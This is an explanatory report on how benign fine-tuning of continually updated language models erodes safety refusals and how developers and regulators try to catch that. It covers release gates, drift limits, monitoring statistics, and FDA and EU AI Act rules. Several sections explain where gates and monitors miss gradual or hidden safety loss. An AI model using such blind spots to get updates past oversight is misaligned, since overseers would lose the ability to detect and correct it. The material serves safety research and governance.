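Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models of seven and eight billion parameters on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. Before this training, a version of Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. After five passes through the 100 examples, it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the requests. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell from 66% to 52%, so the training had weakened more than its refusals. The loss of safety is easier to separate from a general decline in Qwen 2.5, whose unsafe answers rose from 0% to 72.4% while its knowledge score fell by only three points.

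To find the cause, the researchers then measured how strongly each layer of the network favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew more. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the refusal signal's original lead over the compliance signal. This suggests that the model could still detect harmful requests but had stopped refusing them, which would explain why ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%.

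Other studies find less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on five harmless datasets using LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the data and then declined. Both eight-billion-parameter models ended with about as many harmful answers as they gave before training. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) also finds that safety does not consistently improve or worsen across several training methods that use less computation.

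Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. But such errors are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on school maths problems, in one case with the same Llama model and problems that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. Training settings may matter too. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies underestimated the risk partly because they used low learning rates, which keep each change to the weights small. Higher rates generally gave better results on the task, so developers have a reason to use them.

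Training on harmless data may or may not make a model less safe, so a developer has to test each update in several ways. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared hundreds of small models and found that the effect on safety depended on the language of the training data and the language of the test, so an English test could miss a failure in another language. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), some fine-tuned models began with a refusal and then complied. A test that only checked for "I'm sorry" would count those answers as safe.

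### Losses that add up

A product that keeps learning goes through many updates. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama 2 on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. After each stage they computed a safety score out of 100 that combined refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
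| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples in the training data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor uses 500 examples to find the directions in which a change to the added weights would most affect the model's safe answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of this effect. During training, the method removes most of each update's movement along those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety questions. After training on each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, it trains the model on safety examples for another 200 steps.

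Most of the improvement came from restricting the updates, which raised the score after three subjects from 44.2 to 82.4. The test with extra training added only 1.5 points. Performance on the three subjects was slightly lower, averaging 61.4 compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. The model still lost about two points per subject, and nobody has run the method for hundreds of updates. Each stage taught a new field, so the loss per stage may differ in a live product whose updates resemble one another.

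Mixing in safety examples worked less well than the easy repair reported by Guo, Chen and colleagues would suggest. They added the examples after the damage and counted only unsafe answers, while the SafeAnchor score also includes truthfulness and bias. A few refusals may be easier to restore than the rest of a model's behaviour.

Other methods apply at different stages. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) chooses training examples according to how they would change the weights. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimate the risk during training and restrict updates when it is high. They report that models of three to eight billion parameters kept both their safety and their performance. The *Safety Direction Adapter* patch is applied after fine-tuning and needs no further training. In one example, a model that had refused a harmless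 question about the film *Shrek* answered it after being patched. Any repair needs to be tested on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

### What a release gate does

A release gate usually starts with fixed tests. The developer runs every new checkpoint on the same prompts, such as coding problems, harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and blocks the checkpoint if a score falls below a set limit. Cursor's five-hour cycle includes a step like this. Fixed tests make versions comparable, but they can find only the failures somebody thought to test for. They also become less informative if the prompts leak into the training data, so some should stay secret.

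The next step is a staged rollout, in which the developer gives the checkpoint to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. To tell whether the update caused a problem, the developer needs a control group that keeps an older version over the same period. Without one, the developer might blame the update for a rise in complaints on Monday that happened only because people ask harder questions on weekdays.

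If the control group always gets the previous checkpoint, the comparison shows only the effect of the latest update. A second group could stay on the last fully evaluated version, which would reveal the drift accumulated since then. That version's knowledge of software libraries will gradually become outdated, so the developer has to work out which differences between the versions come from lost safety and which come from newer knowledge.

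Detecting rare harms in an A/B test requires large groups. Suppose an update doubles the rate of dangerous answers from one to two per 10,000 conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer needs about 235,000 conversations in each group and some way to judge them all. The test also has to measure the right thing. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a larger group would have made the misleading result more precise without correcting it.

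The last part is rollback, which restores the old weights after a faulty update but doesn't remove the feedback collected while the faulty version was in use. If that feedback includes thousands of approvals for bad answers, training on it would bring the fault back, so the developer must remove it too.

Somebody has to take responsibility for the decision to release an update. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This process suits occasional major releases, but with four or five releases a day, leaders would either delay updates or approve them out of habit. Routine checkpoints therefore need automatic limits, with people stepping in when a result crosses one.

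### The arithmetic of frequent releases

A gate that rarely fails can still fail often if the developer uses it constantly. One release every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of carrying a harmful regression past the gate, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999^1750, or about 83%.

With monthly releases and the same gate, it would be about 1.2%. This comparison makes slow releases look somewhat better than they are, because a month's changes released together are more likely to include a bad one.

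The 0.1% might arise if 1% of new checkpoints are harmful and the gate catches 90% of them. To cut the yearly risk to 10%, the gate would have to catch about 99.4%. Reducing the number of harmful checkpoints helps as much as improving the gate, and quick detection limits the damage from those that get through.

The calculation assumes, for convenience, that failures are independent. But if the gate has no test for insecure encryption, for example, it will miss that fault every time. Failures then come in clusters. There may be fewer bad periods than the calculation implies, but each could last for many releases because every new checkpoint starts from the last one.

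Small losses can add up unnoticed if the gate compares each release only with the previous one. If each release lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, the rate falls by 10 points after 100 releases, or about three weeks, without any single comparison looking alarming. Suppose each version is tested on a fresh set of 1,000 requests and refuses about 95% of them. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two versions by about one point, so measuring a loss of 0.1 points reliably would take hundreds of thousands of requests.

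Comparing each release with the last fully evaluated version solves this without a larger test. With a two-point limit, the gate would trigger after roughly 20 releases, or about four days, though chance could make this somewhat earlier or later. The developer must not reset the baseline after every pass, because each release would then again be compared only with the one before it.

### What a drift limit can measure

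The Oxford group proposes limits on how far a model may move from its evaluated state, with a new evaluation when it crosses one. This requires a measure of distance. A common choice is KL divergence, summed over every possible next word or part of a word y:

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for y and p is the updated model's. Averaged over a fixed set of prompts, it gives one number for each checkpoint and needs no human labels.

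In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tested this on three models with about one billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run on a laptop. They used LoRA to train each model on three tasks in turn, with 500 training examples per task: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After training on each task, they measured the model's accuracy on all three tasks and its KL divergence from the original model on a separate set of prompts.

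Drift was a useful warning sign for Gemma, whose average accuracy fell from 52% to 44% to 32% as its divergence rose from 3.0 to 3.7 to 8.0. Qwen's divergence rose from 0.4 to 3.3 in the final stage, but its accuracy fell by only two points, to 59%. A divergence limit of 3 would have stopped Gemma after its first task, when it was doing best, and Qwen after its last, when it was still better than the original model.

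Across 18 checkpoints, the correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.68. It was −0.85 when the models learned the tasks in the original order, but only −0.29 in reverse order, which could easily be chance. Paula and colleagues conclude that the drift measure needs more validation before anyone uses it to set limits. They also used conservative training settings and no replay, so a product trained differently might show another pattern.

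An average can hide a dangerous change as well. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time, and the updated model does so 50% of the time. If there is only one other possible opening, the divergence for that request is about 0.51. If such requests make up 1% of the prompts and nothing else has changed, the average divergence across all prompts is about 0.005, far below the smallest value in the study. A drift limit therefore needs separate figures for the most important behaviours, along with direct tests of them.

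### Logs and fixed components

The Oxford group also proposes detailed update logs. If a model causes harm, investigators need to know whether the fault came from the original training, later learning or both. A useful log would link each checkpoint to its parent, its training data, its test results and the person or rule that approved it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) offers a common vocabulary for recording details such as what changed, why, with which data and for how long. Logs make rollback and investigation easier, but knowing which examples went into an update doesn't reveal what the model learned from them.

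Another proposal is to separate the stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from those that keep learning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but the weights it adds still affect every answer, so the old behaviour is not preserved. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, the Llama model with extra safety training gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time after LoRA training on 100 examples, and 58.8% after 5,000. SafeAnchor comes closer to separation because it restricts what the new weights can do. A fixed filter outside the model would be more separate still, but it could block only what it recognised.

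The Oxford group hopes researchers will eventually monitor the mechanisms behind refusals directly, which might reveal damage before behaviour changes, but it acknowledges that the tools for tracking those mechanisms as a model learns don't exist yet. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the refusal signal survived in models that complied with most harmful requests, so a monitor that checked only for that signal would have passed them. Their results suggest that a monitor would also have to check whether the signal still determined the model's answer.

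### Monitoring with known error rates

Monitoring after release needs a rule for telling a real decline from chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose hypothesis tests. The developer first tests whether the incoming cases have changed, for example because a hospital has bought new scanners. If they have, the developer tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ chosen in advance. A further test identifies groups of patients with concentrated errors, which the overall average can hide. For example, a 20-point loss for 5% of patients lowers the average by only one point.

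The method has to account for repeated testing. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 1,750 harmless releases a year, would give about 88 false alarms. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical procedures that control such errors across many tests.

Their main test assumes that the loss is within tolerance until the data show otherwise, so it tends to miss real losses when the sample is small. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the tolerance is two points, and the developer has 100 labelled cases from each period. The test would flag the drop only about one time in five. A release gate could instead block an update until the data show that the loss is within tolerance. That is safer but needs more labels, and in medicine labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

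Dolin and colleagues argue for this approach but don't report a trial of it. They restrict it to models that make predictions, such as the risk of a disease, and exclude language models. Even in that narrower field, they cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Medical devices in the United States

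Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve future changes to a medical device in advance, by authorising a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then release the changes in the plan without a new application for each. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what the FDA expects. It is nonbinding guidance that updates a version finalised in December 2024.

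A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their effects. For software that detects bleeding on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners to reduce missed cases. It would specify where the images come from, how the maker keeps test images out of the training data, and the minimum accuracy an update must reach. In the impact assessment, the maker would weigh the benefits against risks such as more false alarms.

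If an update fails its tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as using the same software to look for tumours, may need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality system duties. The maker has to keep records of each change and tell users what they need to know to operate the updated device safely. By law, the FDA can also require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan, and the usual duties to report serious injuries and malfunctions still apply.

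This approach suits updates whose purpose and tests the maker can specify in advance. It is harder to apply to a chatbot because users may teach it something nobody planned. Outsiders also have trouble checking how well the plans work. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found FDA submissions persistently lacked the technical detail needed to judge a model's reliability and changes.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

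The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules specifically for systems that keep learning, but the main ones cover only "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. For instance, if a hiring tool learns from interviews, applicants it wrongly ranks low may never get one, so the tool receives no evidence of its mistake. The article also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

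Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article also says they should be able to remain aware of automation bias, though research on complacency suggests that awareness alone won't keep them attentive.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the developer specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plans, but under the Act the developer carries out the assessment itself for many high-risk uses, including hiring, so no regulator approves the list of changes beforehand.

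None of these duties applies yet. The amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### What the rules leave out

A general chatbot or coding assistant usually falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep their technical documentation up to date. If their models pose "systemic risk", they must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a drift limit for general-purpose models, or a maximum number of small updates a developer may release before repeating a full evaluation.

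California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, but it doesn't define how much modification is substantial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both the Californian law and the EU's systemic-risk rules, so one internal process can serve both. The company still largely decides how often to examine small updates.

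It is also unclear when a company that modifies somebody else's model should take on a developer's duties. EU guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original training compute. If each update used a ten-thousandth of that compute, the company could release over 3,300 updates, or one every five hours for almost two years, before the total reached a third. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that some methods change a model's behaviour substantially with very little computation. Training on the 100 harmless examples that removed most of a model's refusals would also fall far below the threshold.
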